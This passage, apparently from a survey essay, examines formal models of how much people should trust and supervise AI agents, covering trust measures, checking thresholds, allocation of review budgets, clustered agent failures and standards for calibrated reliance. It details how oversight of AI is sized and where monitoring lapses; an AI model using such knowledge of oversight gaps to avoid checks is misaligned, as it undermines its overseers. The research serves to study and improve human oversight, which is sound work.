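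The model therefore measures the trust in a plan Claire has already made, not which plan she should make. The slope is not a finding about Claire either, because when Loi and colleagues explain how to apply the model, they ask her only for her confidence without supervision and take the 0.86 from the formula. A chief executive who thought that spending $65,000 on supervision would raise her confidence to 0.95 would not fit the line, and she would have a good reason to supervise, since the money would add $87,500 to the stakes.

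Their other shape is a logistic curve, which climbs towards certainty without reaching it. Its returns diminish near the top, so there can be a best amount of supervision. However, they require both of its parameters to be positive, so the curve always starts below 0.5. It cannot represent Claire's 0.60 unless one parameter is allowed to be negative.

A more serious restriction is that the stakes must be positive even at m = 0. For the unread change discussed earlier, which saves $20 if it works and costs $10,000 if it fails, the stakes without supervision are about −$1,383 at a perceived competence of 0.86, so the formula gives no value for trust. Yet people often supervise an AI system because it would not be worth using unchecked. Loi and colleagues allow that the stakes might be positive only above some amount of supervision. If the integral started at that amount instead of at zero,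 it would start where the stakes are zero and 1/S grows without limit. When S is a straight line, the integral would then be infinite, and every such machine would get a trust of zero, however long the programmer checked it.

Loi and colleagues also warn against comparing figures from contexts that differ in the goal, the gain and loss, or the price and effectiveness of supervision. In their example, $30,000 of a professor's time might give a doctoral student a 60% chance of finishing the dissertation, but only a 5% chance of an article in a top journal. The price of supervision matters particularly for software. If a tool halves the time it takes to review a change, the programmer's calculated trust rises even if their opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

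### Whether supervision reduces trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, only partly accept the premise that supervision and trust are opposed. They accept it for a narrow kind of trust, which concerns the other party's own willingness and competence. But they argue that relying on someone requires trust in the whole arrangement, and that supervision adds to this broader trust. Supervision can even increase the narrow kind by making the other party more willing or more effective. They distinguish between influencing the other party to prevent mistakes and intervening after a mistake to prevent damage.

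Defenders of the measure can reply that it already separates these things. Claire's confidence of 0.86 resembles what Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust in the whole arrangement. If supervision makes her employees better at their work, her curve p̂(m) rises, and the measure will show more trust on the next project. Suppose that project has the same gain and loss, Claire now gives her employees a 0.70 chance of success without supervision, and she plans to spend only $20,000 on supervision. Her trust rises to 0.81, although her confidence falls to 0.78. This doesn't violate the first axiom, which compares two plans under a single curve.

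This is a good reply, but it leaves much unexplained. Loi and colleagues deliberately leave out anything the person learns while relying on an agent, so nothing in their model makes the curve rise. Part of the original argument is also weaker for machines, because watching a program may not change how it behaves. Correcting an agent can still make it more effective, for instance if the programmer adds the corrections to its standing instructions.

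Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that supervision itself requires trust, because the person has to rely on whoever or whatever does the supervising. Suppose a company replaces its permission prompts with an automatic check that takes no time or other resources from the programmer. The programmer's planned supervision falls and the calculated trust in the agent rises, but the programmer may only have shifted their trust from their own supervision to the automatic check. Loi and colleagues count only supervision that uses the person's own time or other resources, so their measure can't distinguish trust in the agent from trust in the check.

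Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, separates two claims that philosophers often run together. The strong claim is that you don't trust someone with a task if you monitor them on it. The moderate claim is that monitoring erodes trust. Gordon's main counterexample to the moderate claim is a couple, Sam and Alice, after Alice discovers Sam's affair. Sam's promises are now weak evidence, so therapists often support a period of checking, with access to phones and computers and an account of where Sam has been. They also advise a time limit, since the couple may otherwise get stuck in that arrangement.

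Gordon concludes that monitoring is plausibly indispensable to rebuilding trust in such cases. The evidence, which comes from therapists' guidance and case studies, supports the claim that monitoring can help, but does not establish that couples fail without it. It is also unclear how far Gordon's conclusion applies to machines, because part of what helps Alice is Sam's willingness to be accountable. In another of Gordon's examples, which is closer to the case of machines, an experienced colleague supervises a new CIA recruit until the recruit has proved competent. Programmers can treat a new coding agent in much the same way.

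A defender of the strong claim can answer that monitoring comes first and trust later, so the two never coincide. Gordon replies that Alice probably still has some trust in Sam while she checks on him, and that this is partly why she checks on him instead of leaving. This is a fair objection to any account that treats trust as all or nothing, but not to the graded measure, which gives Claire a trust of 0.55 while she supervises.

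Gordon also describes a person who cannot avoid seeing a relative carry out a task but has no suspicions, so the watching does no harm to trust. Gordon therefore restricts the moderate claim to monitoring that expresses an intention to reduce risk, then argues that even the restricted claim is false. The measure works well for the unavoidable glimpse, which takes no effort and adds nothing to m. It works less well for a programmer whose employer requires a review of every change. Those reviews take time, so m is high and calculated trust is low, even if the programmer would happily skip them. Loi and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which a threat stops someone from monitoring, and agree that the threat does not make the other party more trustworthy. But their formula includes only the amount of supervision, not the reason for it. A natural repair would be to count only the supervision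 the person would freely choose, but this would make m much harder to observe.

Loi and colleagues themselves raise the hardest case for the measure. Some people are so forgetful, or so bad at understanding feedback, that correcting them has almost no effect. A manager may still give them simple tasks without supervising them. If they became more conscientious, the manager would have a reason to supervise them more.

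Suppose Claire has a team like this, whose chance of success is about 0.50 however much she supervises. The stakes are about $25,000 at every level, so she sensibly spends nothing on supervision. Her trust in the team is then 1.00, compared with 0.55 for the more capable employees, who respond to supervision. The formula gives 1.00 for anyone left unsupervised, as long as the stakes are positive. The second axiom therefore fails at m = 0, where greater stakes can't increase trust.

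Loi and colleagues reply that they are measuring trust, not trustworthiness, and that circumstances can justify high trust in someone who isn't especially trustworthy. This keeps the theory consistent, but it uses "trust" more broadly than most people do. Most people would say that Claire had given up on the team. A programmer who never checks an agent because it has always been right could have the same measured trust as one who never checks because it ignores corrections. Anyone using the measure should also report p̂(0), which at least shows how well the person expects the machine to do alone.

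### Trust as extended control and as a rate of checking

Two other formulations also link trust closely to supervision, but describe the link differently. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, start from *active inference*, a neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to reduce surprise. When someone moves an arm and feels what they predicted, they experience the movement as their own. Schoeller and colleagues argue that tools can extend this experience, as when a driver thinks about driving to Liverpool rather than about operating the car. On this account, trust in a robot is a sense of control over a partner outside one's own body.

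In one mathematical model, trust is the precision of a person's beliefs about how a partner will respond to the person's actions. Precision is the inverse of variance, so it is high when the person expects a narrow range of responses. Someone with vague beliefs can plan only a step or two ahead, while more precise beliefs make it possible to plan many steps.

Precision alone would not be enough, because it does not distinguish success from failure. For an outcome that is either one or the other, the variance is p(1 − p), and precision is its inverse. A machine that succeeds 86% of the time has the same precision, about 8.3, as one that fails 86% of the time. Schoeller and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring the predictable behaviour to be beneficial, which reintroduces a judgement about success.

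Schoeller and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of supervision from Loi and colleagues. They argue that a person needs continuous feedback from a machine to feel in control of it, so trust should weaken when the person can no longer see what the machine does. They also suggest that boredom may be a sign of over-reliance. If that is right, the testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on may have been both bored and over-reliant. Schoeller and colleagues present no experiment and call their formulation "somewhat hypothetical". They leave open which of several kinds of precision corresponds to trust. To find out, they propose fitting such models to people's choices and comparing the results with established measures of trust.

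*Promise theory* describes trust as a matter of how often one party checks on another. The theory deals with independent agents, human or machine, none of which can make promises on behalf of another. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, divides trust into two parts by analogy with energy in physics. One is a store of trustworthiness built up from past dealings, which resembles potential energy. The other is the rate at which the receiver of a promise checks whether the sender is keeping it, which resembles kinetic energy. The checking rate is

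v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk) / ρ)

V_S is the receiver's assessment of the sender's promise, V_R is the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting it, and ρ is a constant analogous to mass. The receiver decides how much risk to tolerate. If the gap between V_R and V_S is 0.5 and ρ is 1, the receiver checks at a rate of 1 when it tolerates no risk and at a rate of 0.6 when it tolerates a risk of 0.32. Because of the square root, doubling the gap raises the checking rate by only about 41% when the receiver tolerates no risk. If the sender's trustworthiness is greater than V_R, the receiver does not need to check.

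Burgess gets this formula from an argument about units, which are themselves arbitrary, so the square root reflects the analogy with energy more than any observation of how people or programs check on each other. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) instead makes the square of the checking rate proportional to V, which it describes as a measure of trustworthiness. Taken literally, that would mean more checking of more trustworthy agents, so the version with a gap makes better sense. *A Promise Theory Perspective on the Role of Intent in Group Dynamics* (2024) counts all attention to another agent, from idle curiosity to intense scrutiny, as "kinetic mistrust", so a programmer who reads an agent's code to learn from it would be showing mistrust. For Loi and colleagues, such reading is not supervision, because its purpose is not to find out whether the work succeeded or to correct it.

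The accounts differ most when checking takes few resources. Burgess points out that machines can sample each other and people at an almost unlimited rate. He adds that a battery-powered vehicle will have to budget for this differently from a service in a data centre. Suppose a program tests every output of another program for a fraction of a cent. Promise theory treats this constant checking as a high level of mistrust. In the model of Loi and colleagues, trust is close to 1 because the supervision costs almost nothing compared with the stakes.

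## How much supervision a given competence requires

Loi and colleagues' measure describes the supervision a person has already planned. Working out how much they should plan requires weighing the resources supervision uses against the losses it prevents. The right amount depends on the machine's competence, the stakes and how well the checks work.

### Whether to check

Suppose a programmer can either check a change or accept it unread. The change is faulty with probability 1 − p, and a check catches a fault with probability d. If L is what the programmer saves by catching a fault instead of letting it through, a check saves (1 − p)dL on average. It is worth doing when this is more than c, the cost of the check:

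(1 − p)dL > c

With c = $2, L = $50 and d = 0.8, checking pays when 1 − p is above 0.05, so the threshold is a competence of 0.95. At 0.90, a check saves $4 on average, twice what it costs. At 0.98, it saves only $0.80. Above the threshold, no supervision is required, even though the machine is still imperfect. The threshold rises with the cost of a fault, from 0.5 at $5 to 0.995 at $500.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check also rejects 5% of good changes, at a cost of $10 each, the threshold drops to about 0.94. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) considers systems that can follow a cheap check with an expensive one. It measures how often they accept wrong answers, reject right ones and use the expensive check.

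According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, the effort of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Copying fields out of documents is much more work than checking the copies, so a tool that does the copying saves work even if people review everything. In work that depends on judgement, checking a decision takes nearly as much effort as making it, so full review uses up the saving. A more accurate tool helps there only if its competence passes the threshold at which people can stop checking.

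People who can check only a fixed number of cases have to choose which ones. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates which answers to check when nine AI workers vote and a verifier can replace the majority's verdict. If every check takes the same resources, the best policy based on the voting margin starts with the cases where the majority's error rate exceeds the verifier's by the most, since checking those reduces the expected error most. A close vote alone is therefore not enough reason to check, because the verifier may fail on the same cases as the workers.

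### How long to check

A programmer can also skim a change, read it closely or spend an hour testing it. Suppose each extra dollar's worth of checking removes the same fraction of the faults that remain. After m dollars, a share exp(−km) of the faults is left, where k measures how effective the checking is. The total expected cost is

m + (1 − p)L·exp(−km)

One more dollar of supervision saves k(1 − p)L·exp(−km), so it is worth spending until that saving falls to one dollar. This gives the required supervision:

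m* = ln(k(1 − p)L) / k

If the formula gives a negative number, the best amount of supervision is zero. Let L = $100 and k = 0.5, so each dollar of checking removes about 39% of the remaining faults. The required supervision is then about $5.40 at a competence of 0.7, $3.20 at 0.9, and zero at 0.98 or above.

Whenever supervision is positive, the remaining expected loss is 1/k, or $2 in this example. Supervision reduces the expected loss from $30 to $2 at a competence of 0.7, and from $10 to $2 at 0.9. Until competence passes 0.98, a more competent machine therefore saves the programmer work but does not make the result safer. Better checking tools make the result safer because they raise k.

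In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Lijo derives the same curve for people who check AI drafts. The mathematics comes from Koopman's 1940s theory of search, in which the chance of missing a target falls exponentially with search time. In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and causes a loss of 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. At any defect rate above that, a worker who checks optimally lets defects through in 0.85% of drafts. Each tenfold fall in the AI's error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking.

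This rate is constant only if the worker reads for a planned time. If the worker stops at the first defect, the rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are defective and 0.60% when 30% are, so slightly more defects get through when the AI is better. Other assumptions about how quickly people find defects also make the rate vary.

The curve also shows the cost of misjudging competence. Suppose a machine fails 30% of the time and the programmer believes it fails 3% of the time. With L = $100 and k = 0.5, the programmer spends $0.80 on supervision instead of $5.40, and the total expected cost rises from $7.40 to $20.80. If the machine instead fails 3% of the time and the programmer believes it fails 30% of the time, the total rises only from $2.80 to $5.60. Lijo proves that this asymmetry holds in general and recommends erring on the side of suspicion. Measuring only the time spent would favor too much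 trust, because the programmer who trusts too much finishes sooner.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it tended to check either everything or nothing. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The result supports the prediction about over-trust, but not the graded curve. It fits the yes-or-no rule better, perhaps because each figure cost about the same to check, so if one was worth checking, all were. The reviewer was a single model with the costs stated in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about people.

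### Reading a target trust off the curve

If trust is the supervision a person forgoes, then required supervision implies a target trust. A simple scale compares it with the supervision that the same task would require if the machine always failed:

target trust = 1 − m*(p) / m*(0)

The table gives the required supervision for three sizes of loss, with the target trust in brackets and k = 0.5 throughout.

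| Competence | L = $20 | L = $100 | L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $2.20 (0.52) | $5.40 (0.31) | $10.00 (0.19) |
| 0.90 | $0 (1.00) | $3.20 (0.59) | $7.80 (0.37) |
| 0.98 | $0 (1.00) | $0 (1.00) | $4.60 (0.63) |

A machine with a competence of 0.90 has a target trust of 1.00 when a fault costs $20 and 0.37 when a fault costs $1,000. Competence alone therefore can't determine how much a person should trust a machine. The exact figures depend on the choice of scale and point of comparison.

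The scale also inherits a problem from the measure of Loi and colleagues, which assigns full trust to a team left unsupervised because supervision would not help. If faults are so hard to find that checking isn't worthwhile, target trust is 1.00 even for a machine that often fails. The formula assumes that the person will use the machine, so they should first ask whether its work is worth more than the total expected cost, and do without the machine if it isn't.

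### Checking as a source of evidence

So far the calculation has treated p as known. In practice people estimate p from a record, much of which comes from checking. A check can catch a fault and also improve later estimates of p, but minimising the immediate cost leaves out the value of those better estimates.

In Lijo's example, a worker must check 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. If the machine was good enough from the start, all that checking was unnecessary by the formula, but the worker had no other way to find out.

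Evidence also goes out of date. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models an estimate that moves towards the true competence at a rate η as new observations come in, and back towards a starting value p₀ at a rate δ as old ones lose relevance. It settles at

p̂ = (ηp + δp₀) / (η + δ)

With a true competence of 0.80, a starting value of 0.50, η = 10 and δ = 2, the estimate settles at 0.75. If the programmer cuts observation to a fifth, so that η = 2, the estimate falls to 0.65. Without any observation, it returns to 0.50, however good the earlier record was. Forgetting in this way is cautious, since a lower estimate calls for more supervision. A real programmer might instead keep trusting the last good estimate, which would be dangerous if the agent had changed.

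Checking can also mislead if people record only the corrected work. Azevedo calls this *masking*. In a software workflow that Azevedo reconstructed, one stage had a success rate of 0.62 before correction and 0.90 after it. With L = $100 and k = 0.5, a manager who mistook 0.90 for the stage's competence would plan to spend $3.20 on supervision when the stage needed about $5.90. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction.

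Selective checking distorts the record in the other direction. Suppose 80 of 100 changes are routine and 20 are complex, and that 95% of the routine changes and half of the complex ones work. Overall, 86% work. A programmer who checks 8 routine changes and all 20 complex ones should expect only about 63% of the checked changes to work. To correct for this, the programmer can count each routine check ten times, because it represents ten changes. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the programmer checks no routine changes.

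*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses this kind of weighting in simulations where an algorithm must identify the best option from cheap scores that may be biased. Without audits, the algorithm never succeeded. Directing audits to where they reduced uncertainty fastest achieved the same accuracy as auditing at a fixed rate, at about 10% lower cost.

People who supervise less can also lose the skill they need to supervise. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. With the least informative checker in their example, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, detection falls from 99.3% to 21.5%, because the organisation no longer pays for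 staff to practise.

The organisation in this model foresees the loss of skill and still minimises its expected costs. Requiring it always to be able to detect at least half of the errors would raise its costs by about 15% with the best checker and not at all with the less informative ones. These figures come from a numerical illustration, but they show that minimising expected cost and guaranteeing a minimum level of detection can require very different amounts of supervision.

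### Dividing supervision among tasks

Azevedo's broader proposal is the *minimum sufficient oversight principle*: spend as little on oversight as will still meet a quality target. The model chooses a *delegation intensity*, α, for each class of task, which is the share of the work that the AI system may handle under supervision. The cost rises with the square of α. Azevedo also multiplies it by 1/√(p(1 − p)), a weight from the geometry of statistics that is large when competence is close to 0 or 1. Minimising this cost, while requiring the average of α × p to reach the target, makes α proportional to

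p√(p(1 − p))

up to a ceiling that depends on the system's record. The expression peaks at a competence of 0.75. Azevedo's explanation is that review has diminishing returns when most of the work needs redoing, and rarely finds anything when nearly all of it is right.

That explanation suits an amount of review better than a share of delegated work. Taken literally, the formula gives an agent with a competence of 0.98 the same intensity as one with a competence of 0.30, about 42% of the peak. It is hard to see why anyone would want that. Even as an amount of review, the intensity conflicts with the required-supervision curve, where supervision keeps rising as competence falls. The peak results from how Azevedo weights the cost, and no data from real supervisors support that weighting.

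Azevedo's formula for review capacity is easier to defend. If reviewers look at a share r of the outputs and catch a share d of the faults in them, the delivered quality is p + (1 − p)dr. To reach a target quality, they must therefore review at least

r = (target − p) / ((1 − p)d)

For a competence of 0.55, a catch rate of 0.65 and a target of 0.80, the share that needs review is about 85%. It falls to about 51% at a competence of 0.70. Reviewing everything would bring the weaker agent only to 0.84, so it cannot meet a target of 0.90, and Azevedo recommends not delegating the task under the current design. The required-supervision curve has no such limit, because it assumes that enough checking can find almost any fault. The two parts of Azevedo's model are also inconsistent. The optimisation counts only successes that needed no correction, so it would rule out the target of 0.80 for the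 weaker agent even with 85% review.

Azevedo also proves a theorem about the best performance that a given review budget allows. The theorem treats the agent as a noisy communication channel that review makes less noisy, and assumes that every task has the same independent chance of review. The proof relies on encoding tasks with redundancy, as engineers encode messages, and few workplaces could do this. Azevedo tested the other results mostly in simulations built on the model's assumptions, where agents did not adapt to the reviewer. The reconstructed workflow, with 2,400 items, is the closest the paper comes to a field test.

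Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a firm that doesn't know in advance where its AI is reliable. The AI predicts how customers would answer many survey questions, and the firm can buy a limited number of human answers to correct the predictions. With n human answers to a question, the variance of the corrected estimate is A/n, where A is the variation in human answers that remains after the best use of the AI's prediction. If the firm knew A for every question, it would buy answers in proportion to

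√(wA / c)

Here w is the importance of the question and c is the price of an answer. Quadrupling A doubles the number of answers a question gets. The quantity A differs from an error rate, because an AI that always rates products one point too high makes many errors but is easy to correct.

Since the firm doesn't know A, the algorithm starts with a few answers to each question. It then repeatedly picks the question where one more answer is expected to reduce the error most per dollar. Where it has little data, it uses a deliberately high estimate of A, so that it doesn't neglect a question that looked easy by chance. Each answer improves both the corrected prediction and the estimate of A. Ye and colleagues prove that the gap between this algorithm and an allocation with perfect knowledge shrinks at least as fast as ln B/B², up to a constant, where B is the budget. The theorem requires answers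 within a fixed range and some remaining variation in every question. The version of the algorithm it covers differs slightly from the one in their experiments.

In simulations with 100 questions, the algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers to reach the same accuracy as dividing the answers equally among the questions. On a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 people, the reduction was at most 4.5%. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, equal division was more accurate. The main problem was questions with two possible answers. If the early answers to such a question happened to be nearly all the same, the question looked easy, so the algorithm requested few of the further answers that could have corrected this impression. A programmer who stops checking an agent after a few lucky successes makes a similar mistake.

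### Agents that take many steps

An agent that handles a whole purchase, from order to payment, has to get a series of decisions right. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) describe such work as a *Markov process*, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state. They used a log of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company and defined 668 states, each combining the latest activity with details such as the item type and the amount of money involved.

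In their model, a person takes over a decision if the log contains too few examples of the state, a large amount of money is involved, or the next step is too uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by *entropy*. A choice among four equally likely steps has two bits of entropy. The expected cost of a case is the sum of the costs of the agent's decisions, the more expensive human decisions, and a penalty for each error the agent makes on its own.

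This cost gives the yes-or-no rule again. If a human decision costs c more than the agent's and is always right, a person should take over whenever (1 − p) times the penalty exceeds c. Entropy is an imperfect substitute for 1 − p. Suppose the usual next step has a probability of 0.5 in each of two states, but the first state has a single alternative and the second has sixteen equally likely ones. An agent that always chooses the usual step is wrong half the time in both. Yet the entropy is 1 bit in the first state and 3 bits in the second, so with a limit of 2 bits a person would take over only in the second.

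Pal and Bhattacharya fitted a simple simulated agent to the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent chose the most common next step in the log unless a person had to decide. A case counted as safe if each of the agent's own decisions matched what had happened.

| Entropy limit | Human decisions per case | Cases completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
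| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Lowering the limit from 2.25 to 2.0 bits takes about 8 extra human decisions for each additional safe case, and lowering it from 2.0 to 1.5 takes about 13, so supervision has diminishing returns here too. A company could compare these figures with the cost of a failed purchase. The test used real data but no real AI agent, and it counted every human decision as correct and every departure from the log as an error, even though some departures might have been sensible.

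Errors also accumulate over a case. In the full log, with a limit of 2.0 bits, the agent could have made 72.2% of the decisions alone, but only 49.6% of cases would have needed no human decision. A whole job can therefore require more supervision than a high success rate per step suggests.

### Failures that come in clusters

A coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of that edit. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this with a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. For example, suppose an agent has a background rate of one incident an hour. Each incident raises the rate by one an hour, and this increase halves every 30 minutes. Just after an isolated incident, the rate is two an hour. After an hour without another incident, it has fallen to 1.25.

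Checking is more valuable when faults cluster, because catching one fault also prevents those that would have followed. If each uncaught fault causes half a further fault on average, one uncaught fault results in an average of two faults in total, including itself. This doubles L in the yes-or-no example and raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.975.

Yan and colleagues first tested whether past incidents help predict later ones. They used 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals. On both datasets, a model with incident history predicted new data better than a comparable model without it. They call the analysis exploratory. The coding sessions set aside for testing contained only 52 incidents, and the labels were provisional.

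The choice of supervision was tested only in simulation. A manager can leave a project to an autonomous AI or have a person direct it with AI help, and in the second case also decides how much to check. The manager weighs the project's quality against operating costs, instability and a fee for each handover. A learning algorithm given data on past incidents found a policy that scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. In runs that began with a person in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping that person in charge.

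The amount of human control depended strongly on clustering, the degree to which one incident raises the risk of later ones. In runs that began with the AI in charge, people directed the project 0.9% of the time when this effect was half its standard size, 46.4% at the standard size and 73.6% at one and a half times that size. The fixed cost of human work mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%. These figures depend on an untested assumption that checking weakens the link from one incident to the next. Yan and colleagues add that critical incidents may need a separate emergency override, because handovers in the model happen after a random delay.

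### Where the models conflict

In all four models, directing supervision to where it does the most good works better than spreading it evenly. Azevedo, and Ye and colleagues, both point out that directing it this way brings little or no advantage when the tasks are alike.

Researchers disagree about whether errors are independent. Azevedo assumes that they are. Pal and Bhattacharya used the same assumption to predict a safe completion rate of 40.4% at the 2.0-bit limit, but their simulated agent reached 49.6%. Once a purchase was on a routine path, one correct step made the next more likely to be correct. This fits better with Yan and colleagues' view that an agent's recent history matters. If they are right, a programmer who reviews a constant share of changes checks too little after a fault and probably too much when faults are rare.

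The models also make different assumptions about the people who check. In Pal and Bhattacharya's test, human decisions are always right, while in Azevedo's model, reviewers catch a fixed share of faults. Ye and colleagues allow for inconsistent human answers, with good reason. When people answered the same survey questions twice, their agreement with their own earlier answers scored only 82%, on a scale where the AI's predictions scored 76%. None of the four models includes a supervisor who becomes less vigilant over a long session.

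For anyone who wants to reduce supervision, the most important difference between the models is how failures come to light. In Yan and colleagues' simulation, people can direct the project less than 1% of the time because the manager learns of every incident immediately, even when the AI is in charge. In Ye and colleagues' model, only further human answers can reveal that the AI is unreliable on a question, so the algorithm never completely stops seeking human answers to any question. A program crash is obvious at once, as in the simulation, but a payment that is wrong by a few cents may go unnoticed until someone checks it. Even with equal competence and equal stakes, the payment code would therefore still need regular checks after the supervisor had good reason to stop checking a program that fails by crashing.

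## What counts as the right level of trust

A supervisor who checks too little may have misjudged the machine, or may have judged it correctly and still chosen badly. Telling these apart requires a standard for the right level of trust, and researchers use three. On the *gap standard*, trust is right when it equals the machine's competence. On the *case-by-case standard*, it is right when the person accepts the machine's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. On the *outcome standard*, it is right when it leads to the best results on average. Papers often fail to distinguish the three, although the same person's trust can be right on one standard and wrong on another.

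### An adviser that is right 70% of the time

The gap standard is closest to Lee and See's idea of calibration. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* expresses it as the difference between believed and actual trustworthiness. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that calculates such a difference during use, so that it can step in when the gap grows too large:

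Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust in the system, and M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. Both are between 0 and 1, and Δ is the difference H − M. The person over-trusts the system if Δ is above a chosen threshold, and under-trusts it if Δ is below the negative of that threshold.

Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. Errors cost the same either way, and the person knows nothing else about the questions. They should clearly believe that the adviser is 70% reliable. It may seem to follow that they should take its advice on 70% of occasions, but then they would be right only 58% of the time:

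0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, and a person follows its advice on a random 70% of occasions. The person will be right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The second term covers the occasions when they reject the advice and the adviser is wrong. If they always followed the adviser, they would be right 70% of the time. The person should therefore believe that the adviser is right 70% of the time, but should not use that figure to set how often they follow it.

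The chatbot's measure, H, mixes behaviour and belief. About 85% of its weight comes from whether the person accepts the system's outputs, and the rest from their ratings. If H were a simple weighted average, someone who correctly believed the adviser to be 70% reliable and always followed it would have an H of about 0.95. That is about 0.25 above the adviser's reliability, which looks like over-trust, although the belief is accurate and no other behaviour would do better.

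Ding and colleagues found a different fault when they examined 144 recorded steps from fifteen sessions. They had set stricter thresholds for riskier tasks, but the interventions did not follow the risk. They concluded that a test of calibration should use the evidence itself, not two numbers derived from it. An M of 0.70 does not show how long the system's record is or how its competence varies between tasks.

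### Judging each answer separately

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, applies the case-by-case standard by measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who accepts all output scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. If they can't tell correct output from incorrect, they can improve one score only by worsening the other. The table shows what happens over 100 questions if they choose at random which output to accept.

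| Advice followed | Final answers right | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 70% | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| 80% | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 0 |

At 80%, the person accepts wrong advice more often than they reject right advice, so the case-by-case standard suggests that their main problem is over-reliance. Yet they can improve only by following the adviser more. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. But when researchers sort the errors, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice and diagnose over-reliance.

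Researchers who judge each answer separately don't agree on the labels. Suppose a person answers wrongly, then receives correct advice and changes their answer. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional scheme, but as beneficial over-reliance in a scheme based on technology dominance. In a third scheme, Schemmer and colleagues count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice. They call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

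### Unequal costs, and a person who sometimes knows better

The outcome standard requires knowing what is at stake. Suppose a coding agent reports that a change is ready to release, and such reports are right 70% of the time. Releasing a good change gains $100, and holding a change back gains nothing. If a faulty release loses $200, releasing on the agent's word gains $10 on average, so the programmer should always do it. If a faulty release loses $300, releasing loses $20 on average, so the programmer should never do it. The accurate belief is 0.70 in both cases, but the best rate of reliance drops from 100% to 0%. In the second case, the programmer rejects 70 correct reports in every 100.

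The rate becomes even less informative when the person is better than the machine at some questions. Suppose that 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions are routine and 30 are unusual:

| | Routine (70) | Unusual (30) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 85% | 35% | 70 |
| Person | 60% | 80% | 66 |
| Adviser on routine questions, person on unusual ones | 85% | 80% | 83.5 |

Under the best policy, the person follows the adviser on 70% of questions. Following it at that rate gave poor results before, but it works now because the person knows which 70% to choose. Someone who followed the adviser on a random 70% of the questions and their own judgement on the rest would get only 68.8 right.

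Guo and colleagues separate two kinds of loss in how people rely on an AI. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, because reliance can't be observed when they agree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. *Reliance loss* is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, even if they choose the best cases in which to follow it. *Discrimination loss* is what they lose by choosing the wrong cases at that reliance level. Guo and colleagues express both as fractions of the ideal decision-maker's improvement over always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better.

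In the example, that improvement is 13.5 right answers, from 70 to 83.5. If the adviser's and the person's errors are independent within each kind of question, the appropriate reliance level is about 63%. A person who always follows the adviser has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. A person who follows it in a random 63% of disagreements has no reliance loss, but gets 68.5 right, which is a discrimination loss of about 1.1. The two people have similar scores but need different remedies. The first should consult their own judgement more often, while the second needs help to recognise an unusual question.

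Guo and colleagues measure both losses in terms of payoff because a deviation from the best rate of reliance can be harmless. If the AI and the person are both guessing, for example, every rate gives the same poor payoff. They applied the framework to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that were missing from the original interpretations. The method requires a record of what each person would have answered without the AI, which many studies don't collect.

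### Resolution and specificity

A gap of zero on average is a weak requirement. On the same questions, a person who believes that the adviser is 70% reliable on every question is right on average, but underestimates its reliability by 15 percentage points on routine questions and overestimates it by 35 on unusual ones. Lee and See therefore add two requirements.

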